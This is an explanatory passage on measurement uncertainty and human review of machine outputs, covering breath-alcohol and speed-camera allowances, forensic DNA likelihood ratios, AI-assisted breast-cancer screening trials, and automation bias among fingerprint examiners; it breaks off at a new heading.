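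Scotland shows that the size of the allowance is partly a political choice. It used to have the same limit and prosecution threshold for breath alcohol as England and Wales. The Law Society of Scotland's *Crown cuts drink drive margin of error as new limits come in* reports that prosecutors dropped the margin when Scotland lowered the limit to 22 µg in December 2014. The lowest reading that could lead to prosecution therefore fell by about 18 µg, while the limit fell by 13 µg.

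The old margin was meant partly to avoid regular courtroom disputes about the accuracy of marginal tests. Under the new policy, drivers with readings up to 31 µg kept the right to replace the breath sample with blood or urine. A second measurement by a different method takes more work than dropping a marginal case, but it lets fewer offenders escape.

### Allowances for speeding and drug driving

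In Germany, the authorities deduct 3 km/h from speed-camera readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher ones. PTB (2016), the national metrology institute, explains that the reduced speed also determines the penalty. A driver measured at 74 km/h in a 70 km/h zone therefore counts as driving at 71, and one measured at 73 counts as within the limit. The English authorities use the breath-alcohol threshold to decide whom to prosecute, but they do not reduce the readings of those they prosecute.

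PTB ran a typical camera alongside its own reference system and compared them on 5,136 passing vehicles. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.30 km/h, and none came near 3 km/h. The camera also dropped the digits after the decimal point, which lowered readings by an average of 0.5 km/h. Together with the 3 km/h deduction, this reduced the speeds held against drivers by an average of 3.5 km/h.

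For random errors of this size, a deduction of only about 0.9 km/h would be enough for 99.9% confidence. The larger deduction matches the maximum error that German rules allow for any approved device in use. PTB refuses approval if even one test reading, typically out of several thousand, exceeds that limit.

PTB also calculates that every vehicle in Germany would have to pass the camera 300 million times to produce one error as large as the deduction, but its test cannot support so strong a claim. If 5,136 passes produce no large error, that alone shows only that the true rate is probably below about 1 in 1,700. PTB's figure comes from extending a normal curve more than eight standard deviations from its centre, and a fault such as assigning one car's speed to another would not follow that curve.

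British laboratories make a standard deduction when they test blood for drugs. *Supplementary Technical Notes for Road Traffic Toxicology SFR* (Sharp, 2022) describes the procedure for police forces in England and Wales. The laboratory measures at least two portions of the blood sample, averages the results, subtracts a fixed allowance for the drug in question and reports the remainder as a "not less than" figure. In an example from the Forensic Science Regulator, a reading of 22 µg per litre becomes "not less than 11", with 99.7% confidence. If that confidence level corresponds to three standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 3.7 µg per litre, or a sixth of the reading.

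Outside a drug-driving investigation, the laboratory might report the same result simply as 22 µg. The Regulator warns against comparing such a figure with the legal limit, because it may not allow for uncertainty. If the limit were 12 µg, the 22 µg figure would be nearly twice the limit, but the drug-driving report would show no offence.

Every accredited laboratory that does this work for the prosecution makes the same deduction. If each used its own uncertainty, a driver would benefit from having blood sent to a less precise laboratory. The World Anti-Doping Agency, which sets drug-testing rules for sport, also uses a fixed allowance, however precise the laboratory. In a 2024 consultation draft, the Forensic Science Regulator said a common reporting threshold was needed to keep decisions to prosecute consistent, but exempted laboratories working for the defence. Version 2 of the Regulator's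 code of practice took effect on 2 October 2025, and drug-driving analysis was one of three activities that needed separate transition arrangements, according to the *Technical Bulletin* (2025) from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body.

These allowances do not cover serious laboratory failures. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Lessons learnt review* concerns Synlab, a company that tested drug-driving samples. Police chiefs reported in January 2023 that 1,778 results above the legal limit had been rescinded after a quality failure. A driver's best protection against such a failure is to have an independent laboratory test the portion of the original blood sample that police offer. But drugs can break down in an unrefrigerated sample, as Sharp notes, so a lower second result does not prove that the first was wrong.

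Uncertainty grows when a laboratory estimates a driver's alcohol level at an earlier time, just as uncertainty grows when ball tracking predicts a path beyond the pad. Suppose a driver's reading is 30 µg two hours after an accident, and people eliminate between 4 and 10 µg an hour. The driver's level at the time of the accident would then have been between 38 and 50 µg. The lowest estimate exceeds the legal limit but is below the prosecution threshold. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that prosecutors can use such calculations only if the evidence is easy to understand and clearly persuasive.

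### What the police officer can still add

An officer's suspicion is enough to justify a breath test, but it does not decide the case when the reading falls inside the margin. The prosecution still has to prove the offence, and an officer cannot tell by looking whether a driver's breath contains 34 or 36 µg of alcohol. Under a rule like umpire's call, the officer's suspicion would stand, and a driver with a reading of 38 µg would face prosecution.

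German courts apply the same reasoning when a police officer estimates a driver's speed by following in a car with an uncalibrated speedometer. IWW's *Trunkenheitsfahrt mit einem E-Scooter* reports an appeal court ruling that normally requires a deduction of 10% plus 4 km/h for speedometer errors. The court requires a further 6% to 12% for other errors, such as misreading the dial or a change in the distance between the cars. If the officer's speedometer shows 100 km/h, the court counts only 74 to 80 km/h, compared with 97 km/h for a camera reading of 100. The deduction is larger because greater human involvement makes the measurement less certain.

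An officer's observations can still support a different charge. In Great Britain, it is also an offence to drive while unfit through drink or drugs, and this charge does not depend on a particular reading. Officers can ask drivers to perform physical tasks and record how well they do. The Crown Prosecution Service advises using this charge when a driver's drug level is within the legal limit but there is enough evidence of impairment. It also mentions drivers who are only slightly over the alcohol limit but whose fitness to drive was affected by something else, such as insulin.

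The same observations would do little to show whether a driver was above or below 35 µg. If slurred speech, for example, is almost as common at 34 µg as at 36, its likelihood ratio for that question is close to 1, and it barely changes the 93% probability from a reading of 38. Slurred speech may still be strong evidence that the driver was unfit to drive.

Officers who have reasonable cause to believe that the instrument has not given a reliable reading can require a blood or urine sample instead. Courts presume that the instrument worked properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

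### When the machine reports a likelihood ratio

A breath test measures the quantity that the law limits, but DNA evidence is usually used to answer a less direct question, such as whether a suspect contributed to a mixture of DNA on a knife handle. ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025), published in June as part of the ISO 21043 series, sets requirements for interpreting forensic evidence. The standard does not apply when an analysis directly answers the question. Where interpretation is necessary, it covers both human judgment and statistical models. The Regulator's 2026 guidance is broadly compatible with the standard but makes some more specific recommendations.

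Software for DNA mixtures typically compares two explanations, such as that the DNA came from the victim and the suspect, or that it came from the victim and an unknown person unrelated to the suspect. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the laboratory data would be 1,000 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second.

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA result is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if someone else did. Reading it as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose that, on the other evidence, the suspect and 10,000 other people are equally likely to have left the DNA. The odds that it was the suspect are 1 to 10,000 before the test and 1 to 10 afterwards, a probability of about 9%. If there were only nine other people, the same result would raise the probability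 to more than 99%.

The court has to combine the DNA result with the other evidence jurors have heard, such as the alibi, the witnesses' accounts and the suspect's movements. Jurors don't need to do this by formal calculation. The Regulator advises experts to avoid information irrelevant to their task, such as previous convictions. If an expert had already used the witness evidence to interpret the DNA mixture, the court might count that evidence twice.

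The likelihood ratio also does not show how the DNA reached the knife. The suspect might have used it in the attack or handled it in a kitchen a week earlier. The Regulator distinguishes questions about where DNA came from, what someone did, and whether that person committed an offence. A high ratio for the first question does not apply to the other two, so even with a guard band, the ratio could not determine guilt.

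### Why two DNA programs can disagree

DNA programs examine many locations in the genome where people carry different variants, usually one inherited from each parent. When a sample contains little DNA, the test can miss a variant that is present. Specialists call this dropout, and the programs have to estimate how likely it is.

Suppose the victim carries variants 12 and 13 at one location, the suspect carries 15 and 16, and the test detects 12, 13 and 15. If the suspect contributed, variant 16 must have dropped out. Assume that 12, 13 and 15 each make up 10% of the variants in the population, that each copy of the other contributor's DNA has the same chance of dropping out, and that there is no contamination.

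With a 50% chance of dropout, the probability of detecting the suspect's 15 but not the 16 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. An unknown person could produce the same result in three ways:

- The person carries two copies of 15 (1% of people), and the test detects at least one (75%).
- The person carries 15 together with 12 or 13 (4%), and the test detects the 15 (50%). The victim's DNA hides the other variant.
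- The person carries 15 together with some other variant (14%), and the test detects only the 15 (25%).

These possibilities add up to 6.25%, so the likelihood ratio is 25 / 6.25, or 4, in favour of the suspect having contributed. If a second program estimates a 5% chance of dropout, the same calculation gives 4.75% for the suspect and 5.46% for an unknown person. The ratio is then 0.87, which slightly favours an unknown contributor.

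Programs multiply the ratios from separate locations. If five locations looked like this one, the first program would report a combined ratio of about 1,000 and the second about 0.5, even though both used the same laboratory data and made no arithmetic errors.

Actual programs estimate dropout from signal strength, but can model the signals differently. They may also use different cut-offs for separating a weak signal from noise, different assumed numbers of contributors, or different population data. Some use random sampling, so the same program can give slightly different answers on two runs. Analysts can also get different results by choosing different explanations to compare.

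A speed camera's reading can be checked against a more accurate instrument, but no instrument can measure the correct likelihood ratio for a particular mixture, so laboratories can test a program on mixtures whose contributors they know. A well-calibrated program should produce ratios near 1,000 about 1,000 times as often for real contributors as for non-contributors. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls for calibration and validation under casework conditions. Very large ratios are difficult to validate because directly checking a ratio of one billion would require an enormous number of comparisons with non-contributors.

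The Regulator matches the precision of a reported ratio to the quality of the data behind it. With good and sufficient data, experts report two significant figures for ratios of 10 or more. With limited data, they give only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", along with a verbal description. An expert who relies on experience alone gives no number and must tell the court that other experts might reach a different conclusion.

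Programs can disagree widely even when they report only two significant figures. In the example with five locations, a court that heard only "1,000" would not know that another reasonable-looking estimate of dropout leads to 0.5. The Regulator's code requires reports to state the statistical models and assumptions used, so the defence can question the dropout estimate. Averaging the two ratios would give about 500 and conceal the disagreement. The experts should instead examine whether the strength of the signals elsewhere in the sample makes a 5% or a 50% chance of dropout more plausible.

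## Medical second readings and who settles a disagreement

When two DNA programs disagree, experts have time to look for the reason before a trial. A breast-screening clinic has disagreements between readers every working day, and most of the women whose scans are disputed are healthy. Many European programmes therefore have a fixed procedure in which people look at the scan again before the clinic decides whether to call the woman back.

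In double reading, each of the two readers decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Germany, if either radiologist is suspicious, a consensus conference of at least those two and a head radiologist makes the final decision. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, any two available radiologists discuss the scan, not necessarily the two who first read it. British clinics set their own policy. Some send only disagreements to arbitration, while others also send cases where both readers want a recall.

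The two readings are not always independent. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that the second reader at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm can see the first reader's decision. A second reader who leans towards the first opinion will disagree less often but also catch fewer mistakes.

Arbitration spares many women a recall. In *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Robinson and Johnston reviewed two years of disagreements at one screening unit in Northern Ireland. The arbitrators discussed 815 women, recalled 312 and found 40 cancers. The other 503 women were not recalled, and the figures do not show whether any of them had cancer.

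Double reading also misses some cancers. Germany's programme detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one.

### Recall if either flags, if both flag, or after arbitration

Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have a cancer that screening could find. A radiologist flags 50 women, including 7 with cancer. A computer program flags 60, also including 7 with cancer. Both flag 15 of the same women, of whom 5 have cancer. They disagree on 80 others, of whom 4 have cancer. Neither flags the tenth woman with cancer. Two arbitrators review the 80 disagreements and recall 20 women, including 3 of the 4 with cancer.

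| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if either flags | 95 | 9 | 86 |
| Recall if both flag | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 35 | 8 | 27 |

Recalling every woman whom either reader flags finds one more cancer than arbitration does, but it also recalls 59 more healthy women. That is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 59 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Arbitration finds three more cancers than requiring both readers to flag a woman, and it recalls 17 more healthy women, so it is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 6 times as bad. A clinic that considered a missed cancer nine times as bad would choose arbitration.

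This result depends on the arbitrators' skill. If they picked 20 of the 80 women at random, they would on average recall one of the four with cancer. Arbitration would then find 6 cancers, one more than requiring both flags, and would recall 19 more healthy women. In that case, the clinic would do better to require both flags and avoid the 80 discussions.

### Where the software can go

AI can enter this procedure at three points. It can sort scans before anyone reads them, so that its score determines how many people look at each one. It can replace one of the two readers, so that its flag counts as much as a radiologist's. Or it can check scans that a person has already called normal.

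The Swedish MASAI trial tested sorting. Its screening results are in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The German PRAIM study combined sorting labels with a check after a normal reading (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, tested replacing a reader (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*).

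| | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study | Two radiologists and AI read the same scans |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 | 55,581 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with AI | 20.9 | 37.4 | 28.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, without AI | 19.4 | 38.3 | 29.3 |
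| First-stage readings by people | 44% fewer | Two per woman, as before | 50% fewer |

The rows without AI already differ widely because the programmes invite different age groups and have different recall practices, so only the comparison within each study is informative.

### MASAI and the second reader who was not needed

Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI randomly assigned women at four sites in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, a program that scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. 7.2% of scans scored 10, so about nine in ten women in that group had one human reader instead of two.

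Transpara also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. They were also told to recall women whose scans were in roughly the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they evidently felt free to disagree with the software.

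The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers than the control group, so it had only seven more false alarms. The number of consensus meetings was nearly the same, at 2,023 with AI and 1,958 without.

The trial's main question was whether the extra detection came with more missed cancers elsewhere. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI procedure passed because the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, but the trial has not shown a reduction.

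Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the clinic did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups. The rates imply 93 interval cancers without AI and 82 with it, which gives sensitivities of 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% and 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. The improvement therefore comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening and only slightly from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

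MASAI changed several things at once, so its results combine the effects of the scores, the marks and single reading. All sixteen radiologists worked in one region and used one make of mammography machine. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. The newer version did no better on interval cancers.

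### PRAIM and its safety net

In PRAIM, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites could use a viewer made by the company Vara. From July 2021 to February 2023, a scan counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted a report through that viewer. The software tagged scans it rated highly unsuspicious as "normal". If a radiologist called a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had formed an opinion, which was meant to limit automation bias.

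Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net worked as follows:

| Step | Women | Per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| The software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 15.2 |
| The alert appeared after a normal reading | 2,233 | 8.6 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 4.1 |
| The clinic recalled the woman | 541 | 2.1 |
| Further tests confirmed cancer | 204 | 0.8 |

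Radiologists changed their minds after 48% of the alerts. Half of those changes led to a recall, and 38% of the recalled women had cancer, about twice the share among all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may slightly overstate the software's contribution, because the second radiologist might have flagged some of the same scans.

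The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, and Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn this only after two to three years of follow-up.

Radiologists also corrected the software. They sent 8,032 scans it had tagged "normal" to the consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and the detection of 20 cancers. If the clinics had let the software clear these scans unread, they would have missed these cancers but spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall, about 94 for each cancer missed. The researchers calculated that this policy would have cut reading by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and would still have found 16.7% more cancers than double reading without AI.

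The comparison between the groups is less reliable than the safety-net counts because radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together. This moved suspicious scans, and therefore cancers, into the control group.

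The researchers had to change their analysis plan to give more weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group. Before this adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. Afterwards, the AI group's rate was slightly lower than the control group's. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but unlike MASAI's results, the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment.

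### ScreenTrustCAD and the extra disagreements

From April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists at Capio Sankt Göran read each scan without seeing each other's decisions, and a program from Lunit also read it. If any of the three flagged the scan, it went to a consensus discussion. The researchers could work out which women would have reached that discussion under different combinations of readers.

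One radiologist and the software together flagged 4,972 women, 21% more than the 4,104 flagged by two radiologists. After the consensus discussion, though, the clinic would have recalled fewer women than with two radiologists, 1,556 instead of 1,629, and found more cancers, 261 instead of 250. If the software alone had flagged women, the clinic would have recalled 861 and found 246 cancers, with people still making the final decision about each recall.

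The design avoids having to compare different groups of women, but it relies on the same discussion for every combination, and the arbitrators could see what the software and both radiologists had decided. In a clinic with only one radiologist and the software, arbitrators would not have a second radiologist's opinion. The study also followed women for only three months after screening, which was too short to count interval cancers.

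Another arrangement keeps both radiologists and adds the software afterwards. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, used the software as an extra reader that could send scans to arbitration, and estimated that this detected 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. It doesn't reduce the number of scans radiologists read. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists plus the software would have found 269 cancers but would have needed 46% more consensus discussions than two radiologists alone.

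### What arbitrators do when only the software is suspicious

In ScreenTrustCAD, arbitrators considered 1,898 scans that only the software had flagged. They recalled 87 of the women, or 4.6%, and 19 of those recalled had cancer. The software had marked the right place in all 19 cases.

A later analysis compared these scans with others that went to discussion. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the results were:

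| Who flagged the scan | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, but not the software | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Arbitrators were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the software, but the women recalled after a radiologist's flag were far less likely to have cancer. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that arbitrators were inclined to dismiss the software's flags because they knew two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious.

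Those two normal readings are evidence against cancer, and only about 1% of the software-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis, so recalling all 1,898 women would have been excessive. The 22% isn't proof that arbitrators were too strict, since they may have picked out the few obvious cancers and correctly dismissed the rest. But it is hard to justify applying a much stricter test to the software than to the two radiologists, when more than half of the women both radiologists flagged were recalled and so few of them had cancer.

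Longer follow-up can reveal cancers that arbitrators dismissed. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past scans from 50,000 women at two London screening centres and, after exclusions, analysed 45,602. They replaced the second reader's original decision with that of a Google program. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the scans as they would at work. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer over the 39 months after their scans.

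If the clinics had recalled every woman whom the first reader or the program flagged, they would have recalled about 126 per 1,000, of whom 10 had cancer or would develop it during follow-up. Arbitration cut this to 39 per 1,000, including 8 of those 10 women. With two human readers, 42 per 1,000 were recalled after arbitration, including about 8 who had cancer or would develop it. The program was therefore about as good a second reader as a person, but it did not find cancers earlier.

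Before arbitration, the first reader or the program had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later became interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the shares were 8.8% and 5.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Arbitrators dismissed 93 women with cancer whom the program had flagged. Only 13 of those cancers were among the 352 that the original screening had found. The other 80 were interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening round. The program's reported sensitivity implies that it had flagged about 105 such cancers, so arbitrators dismissed roughly 76% of them. They also dismissed 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, or 74%. For cancers that the original readers had missed, arbitrators were therefore hardly better than chance at telling the program's correct flags from its false ones.

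The program had not always marked the cancer it was credited with finding. The researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those 84, the program had marked only the wrong places, and in another 20 it had marked the right place along with wrong ones. Arbitrators could also compare the scan with earlier ones, which the program did not use, and a spot that has not changed for years is less worrying.

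These results explain why simulations can be too optimistic. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing the second reader with the same program and predicted 17.7% more detected cancers. With real arbitrators at two of the centres, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000, compared with 7.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

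Extra arbitration also offsets some of the time that the software saves. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. Assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, replacing the second reader still reduced total reading time by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

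### Why finding more cancers is not enough

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or radiotherapy she did not need. Doctors usually cannot tell which cancers are overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly all of them.

The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct. Only some cases become invasive. In PRAIM, AI was associated with one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 of that increase was DCIS. Detection of invasive cancer rose less, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and that rise could be due to chance. Of the 204 cancers that followed a safety-net alert, 61 were DCIS.

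MASAI's results are more reassuring. Of its 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive. Each group had three cases of low-grade DCIS, the kind least likely to become dangerous. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the slowest-growing grade, which rose from 67 to 100 cases.

By the end of the interval-cancer follow-up in MASAI, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, including those found at screening. Because the trial assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Some of the 65 extra diagnoses may be due to chance. The rest are either cancers found earlier than they would have been without AI or cases of overdiagnosis. If the cancers were found early, doctors should diagnose more cancers in the control group than in the AI group at the next screening round, and the gap should narrow.

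Finding cancer earlier helps only if treatment then works better. One sign of this would be fewer advanced cancers. The AI group had 82 tumours larger than about 2 cm and the control group had 96, counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers. The difference is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. None of the three studies has shown that AI prevents deaths from breast cancer.

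### Why it takes years to learn who was right

A clinic usually learns within weeks whether a woman it recalled has cancer, but it may not learn for years, if ever, that arbitrators dismissed a cancer. Because radiologists see their unnecessary recalls so much sooner than their wrong dismissals, they could come to trust the software less than they should.

The length of follow-up also changes how many flags count as false alarms. Google's program flagged roughly 105 later cancers in London that would have counted as false alarms in a study that stopped after three months. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) says of another set of scans that longer follow-up might show some apparent false alarms to be correct. But even after 39 months, the program's false alarms in London outnumbered those later cancers by about 30 to 1.

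A later diagnosis doesn't settle who was right about the original scan either. A tumour found two years after screening may have been visible on that scan, present but invisible, or absent. If the software flagged the left side of a breast and the cancer appeared on the right, the flag may appear as correct in a table of results even though the arbitrator had good reason to dismiss it.

Historical comparisons also favour the original readers. In the London study, a cancer counted as detected by screening only if at least one of the original readers had flagged it, so the two readers together scored 100% on these cancers before arbitration. A cancer that only the program would have found could be counted only if it was diagnosed later.

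### Screening programmes in 2026

After the MASAI trial was complete, Gommers and colleagues concluded that programmes may consider its procedure for routine use. In the 2026 position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the organization's expert panel went further and took the trial as confirming a role for AI-supported reading in the future of mammography screening.

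Germany's programme requires two radiologists to read each scan, and PRAIM followed that rule. Eisemann and colleagues want AI-supported reading in screening guidelines, but they say someone still has to define when it can replace a second radiologist and work out the legal consequences.

The British programme has a strong practical reason to change, because the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. In March 2026, Warren and colleagues still described trials of AI in live screening, such as EDITH, as upcoming. Their software could not read 8.7% of the scans, including those of women with implants, so clinics would have to keep two human readers for some women.

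Each clinic would also need to choose how suspicious a scan must be before the software flags it. ScreenTrustCAD's researchers used older scans to set this threshold, aiming to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, and the study found 4% more. Google's program needed a new threshold when it ran in the background at 12 NHS sites because its scores had shifted. If a clinic keeps an unsuitable threshold, its arbitrators may have to review many more false alarms, or the software may stop flagging cancers they would have recognised.

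## Whether the person should see the machine's answer first

The arbitrators in ScreenTrustCAD could see what the software and both radiologists had decided. A clinic could instead withhold some of that information until people had formed their own view. The person can see the machine's answer before deciding, or record a judgment first and then keep or change it after seeing the machine's answer. The person and the machine can also answer separately, and someone else can compare the results.

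If the person sees the machine's answer first and agrees with it, nobody can tell later whether they examined the case or accepted the answer without checking. If they record their own judgment first, that judgment is independent, although the machine can still influence the final decision. If the person and the machine answer separately, their answers stay independent until they are compared, but a third person has to spend time on every disagreement.

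*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a right answer to the machine's wrong one, and incorrect self-reliance as keeping a wrong answer when the machine is right. Researchers can count these mistakes directly only if people record an answer before seeing the machine's. Otherwise, they have to compare people who saw the machine's advice with people who didn't, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data.

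### How copying weakens a second opinion

Suppose a machine and a person each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, both are right 640 times and both are wrong 40 times. When they agree, their answer is correct 94% of the time. They disagree on the other 320 cases, which include 160 of the machine's 200 mistakes.

Now suppose the person sees the machine's answer first and repeats it in half the cases. Both are right 720 times and wrong 120 times, so a shared answer is correct only 86% of the time. Only 80 of the machine's mistakes lead to a disagreement. The last column of the table assumes an arbitrator settles every disagreement and is right 80% of the time.

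| Share of cases in which the person copies the machine | Machine mistakes that lead to a disagreement | Chance that a shared answer is right | Final accuracy after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 of 200 | 94% | 89.6% |
| 25% | 120 of 200 | 89% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 80 of 200 | 86% | 84.8% |
| 75% | 40 of 200 | 83% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0 of 200 | 80% | 80.0% |

Copying makes agreement between the person and the machine less informative. A clinic's records would show two readings of every scan even if the second reader had copied the first every time. Copying doesn't affect how informative a disagreement is, because a person who contradicts the machine has not copied it. In this example the person is right in half of all disagreements, however often he or she copies in other cases.

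If the person and the machine answer separately, the person cannot copy the machine, but both can still make the same mistake. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that arbitration cannot correct these shared mistakes.

### Fingerprint examiners and the computer's candidate list

Fingerprint examiners often see the machine's answer first. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a mark from a crime scene with stored prints, sometimes tens of millions, and lists the most similar ones in order. An examiner then compares the mark with each candidate and decides whether the two match, do not match, or the comparison is inconclusive.

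*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether a print's position on the list affects that decision. Its first experiment also appeared as a journal article in 2012. The researchers gave 23 examiners 160 marks each, with lists of 10 or 20 candidates, making 55,200 comparisons in all. The examiners believed this was ordinary casework. About half the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed first, second or third, near the bottom, or last. Different examiners received the same mark with the match in different positions.

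Examiners missed 502 of 1,832 true matches, or 27%. They missed 26.2% of those at the top, 28.3% in second or third place, 31.3% near the bottom and 26.3% in last place. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Examiners did spend longer on the match when it was at the top, and they were more likely to miss a match lower down when they compared prints quickly. However, in a later experiment with new prints, Dror and Wertheim found no overall effect of the match's position on either missed matches or comparison time.

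The evidence on false identifications is stronger. Examiners made 49, mostly of the first or second candidate. In 37 of these, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which the researchers attributed to probable clicking errors. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top, and some occurred when the true match was further down the list.

AFIS had put the most similar prints at the top, so resemblance might explain some of these errors. Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because examiners made such errors even when the true match was on the list. But a close lookalike can mislead an examiner whether or not the true match is also listed. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the candidates on some lists, and false identifications again clustered near the top. There were only 31, too few to test whether the pattern was equally strong on the shuffled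 lists.

The ranking is also useful, since most matches that AFIS finds are at the top of the list. Dror and Wertheim therefore wanted more research before recommending that laboratories hide the ranking. An examiner may save time by looking hardest at the top candidate, but a match found this way does not independently confirm the computer's ranking.

Changing the AFIS scores affected the examiners less than changing the order. But in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought a face looked more like the perpetrator's when they believed the software had given it a higher similarity score, although the scores were random. All the candidates were innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one as the perpetrator.

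### Examining the trace first

*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a forensic procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene mark alone and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. The procedure limits later changes to the first analysis, and the examiner must document them.

This guards against circular reasoning, in which an examiner notices a detail in the suspect's print and then finds it in a blurred part of the mark. The FBI made such an error when it wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response to that case.

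With an AFIS candidate list, the examiner could describe the mark, compare the candidates in random order without seeing their scores, and record a conclusion on each. The software would then reveal the ranking. If the examiner had excluded the top-ranked candidate, they would have reason to look again, and their notes would show what they had seen before they knew the ranking.

An expanded version of the procedure covers all the information an expert needs and puts the most objective, most relevant and least biasing items first. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a forensic pathologist examines the body before learning anything else about the case. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from the American forensic statistics centre CSAFE, gives laboratories a worksheet for planning this order.

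### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

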